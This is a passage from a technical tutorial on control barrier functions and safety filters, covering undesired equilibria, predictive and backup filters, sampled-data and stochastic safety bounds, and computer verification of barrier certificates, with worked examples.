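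The filter solves a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a quadratic program that allows matrix inequalities. Ong and colleagues prove that its output is continuous if some input always satisfies the condition strictly. They do not prove that the output is Lipschitz, so their safety proof requires the condition to hold slightly outside the set as well. They also extend the method to constraints joined by "or" without shrinking the safe set, and tested it on real drones. A continuous filter must sometimes choose an input other than the nearest safe one, because the nearest safe input jumps at the pillar's corner.

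Infinitely many constraints also arise when a system keeps a fallback manoeuvre ready. The cart can fall back on full braking, so its predicted position must stay non-negative at every future moment s:

p + vs + s²/2 ≥ 0 for all s from 0 to some time T.

If T is long enough, these constraints together describe the cart's viability kernel. On the kernel's curved edge, the only active constraint is the one for s = |v|, when the cart would stop. That constraint's rate of change is v + u|v|, so it again requires full braking.

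A computer can check the predicted position at only finitely many moments, and the cart may briefly pass the wall between them, as in the one-second version of the kernel algorithm. Between two checks Δ seconds apart, the predicted position is at most Δ²/8 lower than the smaller of the two checked values. Requiring a margin of Δ²/8 at each check therefore makes the test safe. For Δ = 0.1, the margin is 1.25 millimetres.

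Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for the inequalities that a filter imposes on the input. If some input strictly satisfies the whole infinite family of them, then on a bounded region a fine enough finite sample gives inequalities that some input can satisfy and that imply all the others. The cart does not meet this condition on the edge of its kernel, where it already needs all its braking force.

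### Stopping at the boundary

A filter that works as intended can still prevent the robot from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot with ẋ = u has its goal at (0, 0), and its task controller outputs u = −x, which would drive it straight there. A disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1, centred at c = (2, 0), is in the way. The barrier function is h = ‖x − c‖² − 1.

At (3, 0), on the far side of the disc, the controller outputs (−3, 0). The gradient of h is (2, 0), so the filter requires 2u₁ ≥ 0. The nearest input that satisfies this is (0, 0), so the robot stops. If the robot starts at (5, 0) with α(h) = h, then h = 8e^(−t), and the robot approaches (3, 0) ever more slowly without getting past it.

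Such a point is an undesired equilibrium. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an algebraic condition for finding all of them. Let F(x) be the velocity under the proposed input. If h is a strict CBF and the goal lies inside the safe set, then x is an undesired equilibrium exactly when

h(x) = 0 and F(x) = δ g(x) G(x)⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ ∇h(x) for some δ < 0.

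The matrix G sets how heavily the filter penalises changes to each part of the input, and is the identity matrix in the ordinary filter. The first equation holds because ḣ = −α(h) when the filter intervenes and ḣ = 0 when the robot is at rest. The second equation means that the correction needed to keep the robot safe cancels its entire velocity.

For the disc, the second equation becomes −x = 2δ(x − c). At (3, 0) it gives δ = −1.5, so this point is an undesired equilibrium. The only other solution on the circle is (1, 0), where δ = 0.5 has the wrong sign for an equilibrium because the robot is already on the goal's side of the disc and can drive away freely.

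In this example, a robot stops permanently only if it starts exactly on the line behind the disc. If φ is the robot's angle around the disc, measured from (3, 0), then a robot sliding along the edge moves at φ̇ = 2 sin φ, away from the equilibrium. The equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts trajectories from one direction and repels them in another. A robot that starts close to the line can still be delayed. From φ = 0.01 on the edge, it takes about 2.9 units of time to reach 120 degrees, where its way to the goal is clear, and each tenfold reduction in the initial angle adds another 1.15 units.

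A wall is worse because it traps robots from a whole region behind it. Suppose the obstacle is a rectangle from x₁ = 1 to 3 and from x₂ = −2 to 2, with slightly rounded corners. A robot that reaches its far side slides along it with ẋ₂ = −x₂ and comes to rest at (3, 0), which is a stable equilibrium. The two far corners also have saddles, where the robot could slide either towards (3, 0) or around the end of the wall.

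### How many such points are there?

Mestres and colleagues found that, in systems with two state variables, if the failure set is bounded and in one piece, the number k of undesired equilibria is odd, with (k + 1)/2 saddles and (k − 1)/2 stable points. They assume that the unfiltered controller always reaches the goal and that there are finitely many undesired equilibria, each either stable or a saddle. The disc has one saddle, and the wall has two saddles and one stable point.

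They also state that if the safe set is bounded and connected, k is even, with equal numbers of each kind. This also requires the safe set to have no holes. If the robot with the disc must also stay within 10 of its goal, its safe set is bounded and connected, but (3, 0) is still the only undesired equilibrium.

In one of Mestres and colleagues' examples, a whole line segment of the boundary consists of undesired equilibria, whichever linear stabilising controller the designer uses. With three state variables, the filtered system can also circle an obstacle forever. In their example, the unfiltered system spirals into the origin, but one filtered trajectory keeps circling on the surface of a ball. They prove that with two state variables, a linear α with a steep enough slope prevents such cycles.

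### Choosing another barrier function does not help

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) prove in *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* that choosing a different h for the same safe set cannot remove a bad equilibrium. If h₁ and h₂ are strict CBFs for the same set, their gradients at each boundary point are both perpendicular to the boundary and point inwards, so one is a positive multiple of the other. Since α(h) = 0 on the boundary, both functions give the same constraint on the input there.

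For example, multiplying the disc's function by ‖x‖² + 1 gives another function for the same safe set. At (3, 0) its gradient is (20, 0) instead of (2, 0), but 20u₁ ≥ 0 and 2u₁ ≥ 0 both mean that u₁ ≥ 0, so the robot stops in the same place.

Changing α does not help either, because it affects how quickly the robot approaches the boundary but not where it stops. For safety filters, Chen and colleagues also show that a stable equilibrium stays stable and a saddle stays a saddle for a broad class of barrier functions.

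### What can help

If the designer makes the safe set a level set of a Lyapunov function for the proposed controller, the filter never has to intervene and there are no undesired equilibria. But such a set contains no obstacles for the robot to go around. Mestres and colleagues note that, in the plane, no safe controller of this kind can bring the robot to the goal from every starting point around a bounded obstacle, so at least one saddle point remains if cycles are excluded.

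Changing the proposed controller can remove the stable traps. In the wall example, a controller that proposes (−x₁ − 2x₂, −x₂ + 2x₁) makes the robot spiral towards its goal. The robot then slides all the way along the far side of the wall and around the end. The only undesired equilibrium is a saddle at the rounded corner near (1, −2). If α is also linear and steep enough, the robot reaches the goal from almost every starting point in a bounded region. However, it takes a longer path even when no obstacle is nearby. A planner that chooses a way around the wall avoids this detour, but filtering a path while the planner is still generating it can leave waypoints stuck at the barrier, just as the robot can get stuck there.

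A Lyapunov function can also show in advance where progress and safety conflict. At (3, 0), moving closer to the goal requires u₁ < 0, but safety requires u₁ ≥ 0. Mestres and colleagues (2024) design a controller that brings the system into the smallest level set of the Lyapunov function with no such conflicts outside it. This is useful if all the conflicts are close to the goal. For the disc, it guarantees only that the robot gets within a little more than 3 units of its goal.

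A designer can avoid deadlock between robots by making them behave differently. Two identical robots that reach a crossing together may both brake and wait forever. Rostomyan and colleagues add a term to the filter's objective that makes one robot of each pair accelerate less than the other, even before the safety constraint becomes active. They derive conditions on this term and on the proposed controllers that exclude deadlock. The barrier inequality can be violated by a bounded amount, so they enlarge the safety margin to compensate. They tested the method in simulation.

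### A topological obstruction

For some systems, the shape of a set rules out a whole class of barrier functions. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) proves this using the Euler characteristic. If a set is divided into points, edges, faces and higher-dimensional cells, its Euler characteristic is the number of cells of even dimension minus the number of odd dimension. A disc consists of one point, one edge (its rim) and one face, so its Euler characteristic is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. A ring has two points, three edges and one face, which gives 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. Stretching or bending the set does not change this number.

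The argument uses the Poincaré–Hopf theorem. Suppose a set is bounded, closed and smooth, and its Euler characteristic is not zero. If a continuous velocity field points inwards or along the boundary at every boundary point, the velocity must be zero somewhere in the set. A ring has an Euler characteristic of zero, and the state can circulate around it without stopping.

The theorem also explains the number of undesired equilibria in the plane. Each stable point counts as +1 and each saddle as −1, and the total must equal the region's Euler characteristic. The region between an obstacle and a large surrounding circle is a ring, whose Euler characteristic is 0. The goal contributes +1, so there must be one more saddle than there are undesired stable points.

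De Sa and Ames's argument for control systems has four steps:

1. Suppose a continuous controller satisfies the barrier condition on a set whose Euler characteristic is not zero.
2. Subtract another velocity field, Z, chosen so that the result still points inwards or along the boundary.
3. By the theorem, the result is zero at some state, so the controlled system's velocity there equals Z.
4. Some input must therefore produce the velocity Z at that state.

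If no input can produce Z at any state in the set, the controller cannot exist.

One example is the system ẋ = x + u in the plane, where the input must have length exactly 1 and the state must stay in the unit disc. Every state in the disc has a safe input. On the boundary it is u = −x, which stops the state. Suppose a continuous controller chose a safe input everywhere. Subtracting the outward-pointing field Z = x from the resulting velocity would leave a continuous field that points inwards on the boundary, and such a field must be zero somewhere in the disc. The velocity at that point would be x, which requires u = 0, and that input is not permitted. So although a safe input exists at each state, no continuous controller can choose one everywhere.

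Their other main example is a satellite that can turn about two of its axes but not directly about the third. It can still reach any orientation by combining turns, as a car can move sideways by a series of manoeuvres. Systems whose velocity is restricted in this way are called nonholonomic. Let Z be a slow rotation about the third axis. No input can produce Z in any orientation, however slow the rotation is. Adding a sufficiently small Z to a velocity that points strictly inwards leaves it pointing inwards, so the argument applies. For any smooth set of orientations whose Euler characteristic is not zero, the satellite has no strict CBF. It also has no CBF that holds in a region around the set and can be satisfied by a continuous controller there.

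The satellite can still be safe, because with zero input it does not move and so stays in any set it starts in. The theorem rules out a continuous controller that also satisfies the barrier inequality just outside the set, and so would bring the satellite back after a disturbance. It does not cover controllers that switch abruptly or change with time.

A set that passes the test may still have no strict CBF. One example is a car that can drive forwards and backwards and turn on the spot, in a round room where it may face any direction. The set of allowed states combines a disc of positions with a circle of headings, so its Euler characteristic is 1 × 0 = 0 and the theorem does not apply. But when the car is at the wall and facing along it, no input immediately changes its distance from the wall. Every barrier function for this set therefore has ḣ = 0 at that state, so none is strict.

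## How long does a safety guarantee last?

The CBF inequality constrains the input at a single instant, but the theorem built on it covers all future time because the filter enforces the inequality at every instant. An input that satisfies the inequality now keeps the state in the safe set, where the filter can find another such input a moment later.

This step depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the present state alone. Every state the system may reach later must have an allowed input that satisfies the inequality. The controller must react continuously, the equations must have a solution for all time, and the model must predict ḣ correctly or with an error that the inequality allows for. The guarantee ends when any of these assumptions fails. If the cart's motor overheats after ten seconds and loses half its force, a proof that assumed full braking covers only those ten seconds.

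### Why a short lookahead fails

Simulating a short way ahead doesn't guarantee lasting safety, though it looks easier than finding an invariant set, because a state can pass the check when a crash is already unavoidable. Suppose a controller accepts a state if some plan keeps the cart off the wall for the next half second. From (p, v) = (2, −3), half a second of full braking takes the cart to p = 2 − 1.5 + 0.125 ≈ 0.63, so the state passes. But the cart is still moving toward the wall at 2.5 and needs another 3.1 units to stop. Even with full braking from the start, the check first fails after about 0.26 seconds, half a second before the crash.

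The check becomes reliable if the plan must also end in a known safe set. For the cart, that set can be all stationary states with p ≥ 0, since a stationary cart can stay where it is. The cart needs 3 seconds to stop from (2, −3), and by then it would be at p = −2.5. No plan of any length meets the new requirement, so the controller rejects the state.

With a short horizon, this requirement also excludes safe states. The cart can stop within half a second only if its speed is at most 0.5, so the controller would reject a cart at (100, −3). With a horizon of T seconds, the controller accepts approaching carts with p ≥ v²/2 and |v| ≤ T. A longer horizon lets it accept more of the viability kernel but requires more computation.

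A long enough lookahead can work without a condition on where the plan ends. A cart that can no longer stop in time hits the wall within |v| seconds, so if its speed never exceeds 3, a three-second lookahead detects every such case. This requires a bound on how long a system can take to fail once failure is unavoidable, and for most systems nobody has one.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans a whole sequence of inputs at every step but applies only the first. As Schoellig and colleagues describe it, the filter takes the current state x₀ and the proposed input u_d and solves

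minimise ‖u₀ − u_d‖²  subject to  xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ),

where every input must be allowed, every state must lie in the constraint set, and the last state, x_N, must lie in a terminal set S_f. The terminal set is a safe set that the designer already knows, and it can be small. If the proposed input can begin a plan of this kind, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter picks the nearest input that can.

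The guarantee rests on recursive feasibility, which means that if the problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step. The proof constructs the next solution from the present one:

1. The filter has found inputs u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that lead through safe states to x_N in S_f.
2. It applies u₀, and if the model is exact, the system arrives at x₁.
3. The remaining inputs, u₁, …, u_N₋₁, still lead from x₁ to x_N.
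4. Because S_f is controlled invariant, some allowed input keeps the state in S_f for one more step. Adding it to the end gives a new plan of N inputs.

The new plan satisfies every constraint, so the next problem has a solution, and by induction so do all later ones. The controller can also use this plan if its solver runs out of time.

For example, suppose the cart holds each input for one second and the filter plans three steps ahead. At (4, −2) the task controller proposes coasting. The filter finds the plan 0, 1, 1, which takes the cart through (2, −2) and (0.5, −1) to rest at (0, 0), so it lets the cart coast. One second later, at (2, −2), the task controller again proposes coasting. No acceptable plan now starts with coasting, but the remaining inputs from the previous plan, 1, 1, followed by 0, still work, so the filter brakes at full power.

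The optimiser can choose any inputs along the way, so the filter accepts many more states than S_f contains. As the horizon grows to infinity, the accepted set approaches the viability kernel, as Didier and Zeilinger note in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024). However, the filter must solve an N-stage optimisation problem at every step. This problem is a quadratic program for linear dynamics with flat-sided constraint sets, but is generally non-convex for nonlinear dynamics.

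Step 2 of the proof fails when the real system doesn't reach x₁ exactly. Robust versions tighten the constraints along the plan so that the leftover plan still satisfies them under disturbances up to a known size. In practice, engineers often let the plan violate the state constraints with a penalty, because otherwise sensor noise can leave the problem without a solution. Didier and Zeilinger point out that the guarantee then generally no longer holds once a violation occurs.

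An earlier method restores safety after a disturbance by solving two optimization problems at each step. The first finds the smallest constraint violation that any plan must accept, and the second filters the input while allowing no more than that violation. The smallest violation, as a function of the state, acts as a CBF for the whole planning problem and brings the system back to the safe set. Didier and Zeilinger avoid solving both problems online by learning an approximation of this function in advance and looking only one step ahead. They prove that the system still returns to a region around the safe set, whose size depends on the approximation error and the disturbances.

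### Backup controllers

A designer who already has a manoeuvre that usually leads to safety does not need to optimise a plan. A backup controller is a fixed rule, such as braking to a stop, paired with a small backup set that the rule keeps forward invariant. The filter simulates the rule from the current state for T seconds. If the simulated trajectory avoids the failure set and ends in the backup set, the current state is safe, because the system could follow that trajectory and then stay in the backup set for ever.

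Model predictive shielding is one way to use such a controller. The shield simulates the proposed input for one step, then simulates the backup controller from the resulting state. If the backup trajectory is safe, the shield allows the proposed input. Otherwise, it applies the backup input, which is safe because the previous check already covered it. A backup CBF instead corrects the proposed input gradually, by limiting how fast the safety margin at each moment of the simulated trajectory may fall.

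The filter accepts only states from which the backup manoeuvre is safe. If the cart's backup controller brakes at half force, it needs a distance of v² to stop. At (3, −2) that is 4 units, so the filter rejects the state, although full braking would stop the cart in 2. A predictive filter with a long enough horizon would accept the state. Some designers enlarge the accepted set by combining several backup controllers, or by simulating the task controller for as long as possible before switching to the backup.

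### Predicted-flow control barrier functions

In *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, Safari and Hoagg (2026) combine a flexible plan with a small optimisation problem that always has a solution. Their controller keeps a plan of inputs for the next T seconds and adjusts it continuously instead of solving for a new one at each step.

A list of numbers θ describes the plan, for example the inputs at evenly spaced moments with straight lines between them. Given the current state and θ, the model predicts a trajectory φ(τ) for 0 ≤ τ ≤ T. Two numbers summarise its safety:

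ψ_m = min over τ of h_s(φ(τ)),  ψ_t = h_b(φ(T)).

Here h_s is non-negative on the constraint set, and h_b is non-negative on a known backup set. The plan is acceptable if ψ_m and ψ_t are both non-negative. The controller treats ψ_m and ψ_t as barrier functions of the state and the plan together. At every instant it chooses the input u and the rate at which θ changes so that neither function falls too fast.

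With limited inputs, there may be no such choice. Suppose the cart is at (4, −2) and the plan is to coast for one second and then brake for two, which would stop it exactly at the wall. After coasting for 0.1 seconds, the cart is at (3.8, −2). If θ has not changed, the plan is still to coast for a full second, and the cart would stop 0.2 beyond the wall. So θ has to change fast enough to account for the time already spent coasting.

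Safari and Hoagg solve this with a third quantity, the planning-time shift γ, which is how much of the plan to skip. The controller also chooses how fast γ changes. It can always apply the planned input, keep θ fixed and increase γ at the same rate as time. The cart at (3.8, −2) then has γ = 0.1, and the plan has it coast for another 0.9 seconds before braking. The predicted trajectory is the rest of the old one. It ends at the same state, so ψ_t does not change, and its minimum margin is taken over a shorter stretch, so ψ_m cannot fall. Both inequalities therefore hold for any class-K functions the designer picks, which is the recursive-feasibility argument in continuous time.

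If γ reaches T, the plan has run out, but the system is then in the backup set and the backup controller takes over. A penalty on increases in γ makes the controller shorten its horizon only when necessary. The rest of the objective steers the plan towards lower cost, so the same optimisation handles both the task and safety. When the input limits are linear, this optimisation is a quadratic program, which Safari and Hoagg call FlowBarrier.

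Safari and Hoagg simulated a wheeled robot among 46 round obstacles inside a square wall. Its plan covered 4 seconds and had 160 parameters, and the controller updated it every 5 milliseconds. FlowBarrier reached the goal in 88 of 100 runs, and nonlinear predictive control with the same terminal set did so in 85. A separate planner reached it in 44 runs with a backup CBF as its safety filter and in 37 with an ordinary CBF. Only the ordinary CBF filter violated the constraints, in 8 runs, because its quadratic program became infeasible. They also report that FlowBarrier had the lowest computation time of the four methods and was the only one whose predicted trajectories, as well as its actual ones, were always safe.

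The 12 remaining FlowBarrier runs got stuck, so guaranteed feasibility does not guarantee progress. The proof also assumes exact knowledge of the robot and its surroundings. The program checks the predicted trajectory only at a finite number of moments. Once γ has reached T, the controller cannot lengthen its horizon again. Safari and Hoagg describe a way to restart planning from the backup set, but it may not find an acceptable plan.

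### Control at sampling instants

Digital controllers measure the state at intervals and hold each input until the next measurement. This can break a guarantee that is valid in continuous time. Take the robot on a line with ẋ = u, a wall at x = 0 and the constraint u ≥ −5x. If the controller applies u = −5x continuously, the robot never reaches the wall. If it holds the input for 0.25 seconds, the position changes from x to

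x + 0.25 × (−5x) = −0.25x.

A robot that starts at 1 crosses the wall after 0.2 seconds and is at −0.25 when it next measures its position. The next input sends it back to 0.0625, and then it crosses again. Holding the input for Δ seconds changes x to (1 − 5Δ)x, so the robot stays safe only if Δ is at most 0.2.

The discrete-time CBF condition avoids this by using the next measured state instead of the current rate of change:

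h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − s)h(xₖ),  with 0 < s ≤ 1.

Applying this inequality k times gives h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − s)ᵏh(x₀), so h stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. For the robot, the condition is u ≥ −4sx when Δ = 0.25. The robot may reach the wall in one step but not cross it if s = 1, and it covers at most a fifth of the remaining distance per step if s = 0.2.

One disadvantage is that h(xₖ₊₁) may not be linear in the input, even when the dynamics are. For example, when a robot must avoid a circular obstacle, the safe inputs are those that put the robot outside a disc. These inputs do not form a convex set, so the filter's problem is no longer a quadratic program.

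For linear systems with convex constraints, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, keep the problem convex. They take a convex safe set that contains the origin and find the factor by which it must be scaled to put the state on its boundary. They define h as 1 minus that factor, so a state halfway from the origin to the boundary has h = 0.5. They prove that this h satisfies the discrete-time condition. On an electric motor drive that measures its state every 150 microseconds, their filter took at most 28.04 microseconds to compute an input, because they had solved the quadratic program in advance for all relevant states.

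The discrete-time condition does not constrain the motion between measurements. The robot on a line moves straight from one measured position to the next, so it cannot enter an unsafe state in between. But the cart can pass the wall between two measurements, as it did in the one-second version of the kernel algorithm.

The usual correction is to add a margin to the continuous-time inequality. Suppose the state never moves faster than M, and for a fixed input the value of ḣ + α(h) changes by at most L per unit of distance. During a hold of Δ seconds, that value can fall by at most LMΔ. The filter therefore requires

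ḣ + α(h) ≥ LMΔ

at each measurement, and the original inequality then holds until the next one.

If the robot's top speed is 2, then L = 5, M = 2 and Δ = 0.25 give a margin of 2.5. The constraint becomes u ≥ −5x + 2.5, and the robot stops 0.5 from the wall. Measuring every 0.01 seconds would reduce that distance to 0.02. The margin can also make the constraint impossible to satisfy. With Δ = 0.25, a robot that starts less than 0.1 from the wall would have to retreat faster than its top speed, so the guarantee covers a smaller set of starting states.

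### Random disturbances

Some disturbances have no largest value. Engineers often model sensor noise or gusts with a normal distribution, in which any size is possible, though large values are rare. No controller can then keep the state in a bounded set for ever. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the example

xₖ₊₁ = uₖ + dₖ,

where the state must stay between −1 and 1 and dₖ has a standard normal distribution. The best input is always zero, but the state still leaves the set with a probability of 32 per cent at each step. The chance of lasting ten steps is about 2 per cent. With weaker noise the system lasts longer, but if every step carries at least some fixed risk of exit, the system eventually leaves.

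Requiring the CBF inequality to hold on average does not keep a randomly disturbed system safe, because it doesn't control how far individual trajectories spread around the average. Suppose the robot on a line moves with average velocity −x, which satisfies ḣ ≥ −h for h = x, but is also pushed continuously at random. Its average position, x₀e^(−t), never reaches the wall, but almost every individual trajectory eventually does. With x₀ = 1 and pushes that add a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability of having touched the wall is 0.58 after one unit of time and 0.94 after three.

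A useful guarantee has to specify a period of time and a probability. The K-step exit probability is the chance that the system leaves the safe set within the next K steps.

### A bound from Ville's inequality

Suppose that h never exceeds some number B and that, at every step, the controller ensures

E[h(xₖ₊₁) | xₖ] ≥ αh(xₖ).

The left-hand side is the expected next value of h, given the current state. Here α is a constant between 0 and 1 rather than a class-K function, and it corresponds to 1 − s in the discrete-time condition.

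The bound comes from Ville's inequality, which applies to supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game. If such a quantity W is never negative and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever rises above λ is at most W₀/λ. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding more than £10.

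The barrier function h has to stay high, while Ville's inequality limits how far something rises. Cosner and colleagues therefore turn h upside down and rescale it:

Wₖ = α^(−K)B − α^(−k)h(xₖ)  for k = 0, 1, …, K.

This quantity is never negative, because h ≤ B and α^(−k) ≤ α^(−K). It is a supermartingale, because

E[Wₖ₊₁ | xₖ] ≤ α^(−K)B − α^(−(k+1)) × αh(xₖ) = Wₖ.

If h becomes negative at any step up to K, then Wₖ rises above α^(−K)B. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most W₀ divided by α^(−K)B, which gives

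P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h₀/B)α^K,

where h₀ is the starting value of h.

For h₀/B = 0.9 and α = 0.999, the upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.67 after 1,000. A controller that acts 100 times a second takes 1,000 steps in ten seconds, so the guarantee is weak after ten seconds even though the condition lets the expected margin shrink by at most 0.1 per cent per step.

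The true risk can be much lower than the bound. For K = 0 the bound is already 0.1, although the starting state is certainly safe. The bound also doesn't depend on the variance of the noise. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues ran 500 simulations of a point mass pushed towards the wall of a square and found that it failed much less often than a bound of this kind allows.

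A controller can also fail to meet the condition if it uses the average next state in place of the average next value of h. If h = 1 − x² and the next state has mean m and variance σ², the expected value of h is 1 − m² − σ², which is σ² less than its value at the mean state. Cosner and colleagues add a term to the filter to account for this difference. In simulation, a four-legged robot walking along a path one metre wide left the path less often and by smaller distances with their filter than with a standard one.

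Continuous-time systems have a similar bound. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, use a function b that is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on the failure set. If its expected rate of change is never positive, the probability of ever failing is at most b(x₀), with no time limit. But on a bounded set where the noise never vanishes, no such function exists. They therefore allow b to rise on average, by requiring only that its expected rate of change is at most −ab + β for constants a ≥ β > 0. The probability of failing within T seconds is then at most

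1 − (1 − b(x₀))e^(−βT).

With b(x₀) = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this is 0.19 after 100 seconds and 0.67 after 1,000, the same as in the discrete-time example.

### A bound that depends on the noise

Freedman's inequality, another result about supermartingales, takes the size of the noise into account. In their 2024 paper, Cosner and colleagues make two assumptions about each step. The value of h never falls short of its expected value by more than δ, and its variance, given the current state, is at most σ². The exit probability is then at most

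H(λ, ξ) = (ξ² / (λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) e^λ,  with λ = α^K h₀/δ and ξ² = σ²K/δ².

Larger noise raises ξ and with it the bound. The table compares the two bounds for the same example, with B = 10, h₀ = 9, α = 0.999 and δ = 1:

| Steps | Ville | Freedman, σ = 0.1 | Freedman, σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.000006 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

For small noise and a short period, Freedman's bound is lower than Ville's by a factor of more than 30,000, but for larger noise over 1,000 steps it is looser. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is tighter when σ²K is small compared with the margin and h₀ is not too close to B. They also mention that summing the variance more carefully lowers the 0.61 in the table to 0.36.

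Freedman's inequality doesn't require an upper bound on the barrier function h. This matters for robots because the most natural choice of h is often the distance to an obstacle, which can be arbitrarily large. Cosner and colleagues used Freedman's inequality to bound the collision risk of a simulated two-legged robot walking past an obstacle, where Ville's inequality would not apply.

If each disturbance has a known maximum, a guarantee for all time is possible again, but it may be too weak to use. Consider xₖ₊₁ = 0.99xₖ + dₖ, where the state should stay non-negative and no disturbance exceeds 1 in size. A system that starts at zero can never fall below −100, and it cannot fall below about −63 in the first 100 steps. If the disturbances average zero and have a standard deviation of at most 1/3, a version of Freedman's bound limits the chance of falling below −20 in those 100 steps to 2 per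 cent.

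## How is a barrier function proved correct?

All of these guarantees, including the bounds on probability, depend on an inequality that must hold at every state in some region. Algebra was enough to prove it for the cart, but for larger systems a computer has to find the proof. The methods differ in which functions they can handle and in what we can conclude when they fail to find a proof.

### The conditions to prove

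Suppose the controller is already fixed, so that the state moves with velocity F(x). A barrier certificate B, which proves that no starting state leads to failure, has to meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every state in the failure set.
3. Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · F(x) ≤ 0 at every state.

For example, suppose that ẋ = −x, the system starts anywhere with |x| ≤ 1, and the failure set is |x| ≥ 2. The function B = x² − 2 is at most −1 on the starting states and at least 2 on the failure set. Its rate of change is Ḃ = 2xẋ = −2x², which is never positive. B therefore starts below zero and cannot rise, so the system never reaches the failure set. The function x² − c is also a valid certificate for any c with 1 ≤ c < 4.

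This sign convention is the reverse of the one for a CBF, which is non-negative on the safe set. In the CBF convention, the same certificate is h = 2 − x². Many papers on neural networks also use the CBF convention for barrier certificates, so a reader has to check which convention a paper uses.

The third condition is stricter than necessary. As in Nagumo's theorem, checking the boundary is enough, which here means requiring Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0. The strict inequality also rules out a zero gradient there. The example satisfies this condition, since Ḃ = −4 on the boundary.

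For a CBF, the proof must also show that a suitable input exists at every state in the set. One common way to avoid searching for an input at each state works when every input has its own fixed limits, because ḣ is then highest with each input at one of its limits. With |u| ≤ 1, the highest possible ḣ is L_f h + |L_g h|, which does not contain u. For the cart's function h = p − v²/2, this is v + |v|, which is 0 while the cart is approaching the wall, so the condition holds.

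The other way is to propose a particular controller together with h and verify the closed loop. If verification succeeds, the set is controlled invariant, because the controller supplies the inputs that keep the state inside it. If it fails, only that controller has been ruled out. For example, a cart that leaves the set while coasting might have stayed inside by braking.

### Sums of squares

A polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials. The example has a proof of this kind:

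−Ḃ = 2x²
−B = 1 + (1 − x²)
B = 2 + (x² − 4)

The first line is a square. In the second, 1 − x² is non-negative at every starting state, so B is negative there. In the third, x² − 4 is non-negative on the failure set, so B is positive there. Anyone can check these identities by multiplying them out.

For larger polynomials, a computer looks for a positive semidefinite matrix Q such that the polynomial equals zᵀQz, where z is a list of simple terms such as x, y and xy. With z = (x, y), for example, it can write 2x² − 2xy + y² as x² + (x − y)². Finding Q is a semidefinite programming problem. If the condition only has to hold in part of the state space, the computer also looks for sum-of-squares polynomials to multiply terms such as 1 − x².

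*Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (Clark, 2021) applies this approach to CBFs. With unlimited inputs, the controller can produce any ḣ wherever L_g h is not zero. The CBF condition can therefore fail on the boundary only at a state where h = 0, L_g h = 0 and L_f h < 0. Clark uses the Positivstellensatz, a theorem of algebraic geometry, to prove that no such state exists. The theorem guarantees that if a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution, there is an algebraic identity that proves it. A sum-of-squares program can search for this identity.

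The method needs polynomial dynamics and a polynomial barrier function, whose degree the engineer has to choose. One standard test system with only two state variables reportedly has no certificate of this kind below degree 6. The matrix Q grows quickly with the number of variables. For a general polynomial of degree 6, it has 84 rows with 6 variables and 455 with 12.

If the program finds no sum of squares, the condition may still be true. For example, the polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative but is not a sum of squares. The program can also appear to prove a false condition, because the solver works with rounded numbers and may return a matrix that is not quite positive semidefinite. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) warns that certificates from convex optimisation can be unsound for such numerical reasons.

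Finding a barrier function is harder than checking one, because the function and the multipliers are both unknown and the program contains products of the two. *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2022) describes a heuristic that solves an alternating sequence of sum-of-squares programs. The heuristic may not find a valid function even if one exists.

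### Asking for a counterexample

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a given formula. To prove a condition, the engineer uses the solver to search for a state that violates it. In the example, this is an x that satisfies both x² = 2 and −2x² ≥ 0. If the solver proves that none exists, it returns "unsat" and the condition holds everywhere. If it returns "sat", it also provides a state that violates the condition.

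The solver Z3 gives exact answers for polynomials, although it may take too long. Another solver, dReal, also accepts functions such as sines and exponentials, but it allows a small numerical error δ. Its "unsat" answers are correct, but its other answer, "δ-sat", means only that some state satisfies a slightly weakened version of the formula. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) notes that such a state may be a spurious counterexample.

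This can happen even in the simple example. Ḃ = −2x² is never positive, but dReal cannot rule out a positive value because Ḃ is zero at x = 0, which is within δ of a violation. Checking only the boundary is easier, because Ḃ is −4 there.

Counterexamples are also useful for training. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes a procedure in which a neural network generates a candidate certificate and an SMT solver searches for states that violate its conditions. The network then trains on those states and generates another candidate. The loop ends when the solver proves that no violation remains.

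The main limitation is computing time. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that SMT solvers have exponential complexity and therefore scale poorly to deep networks.

### Proofs in Lean

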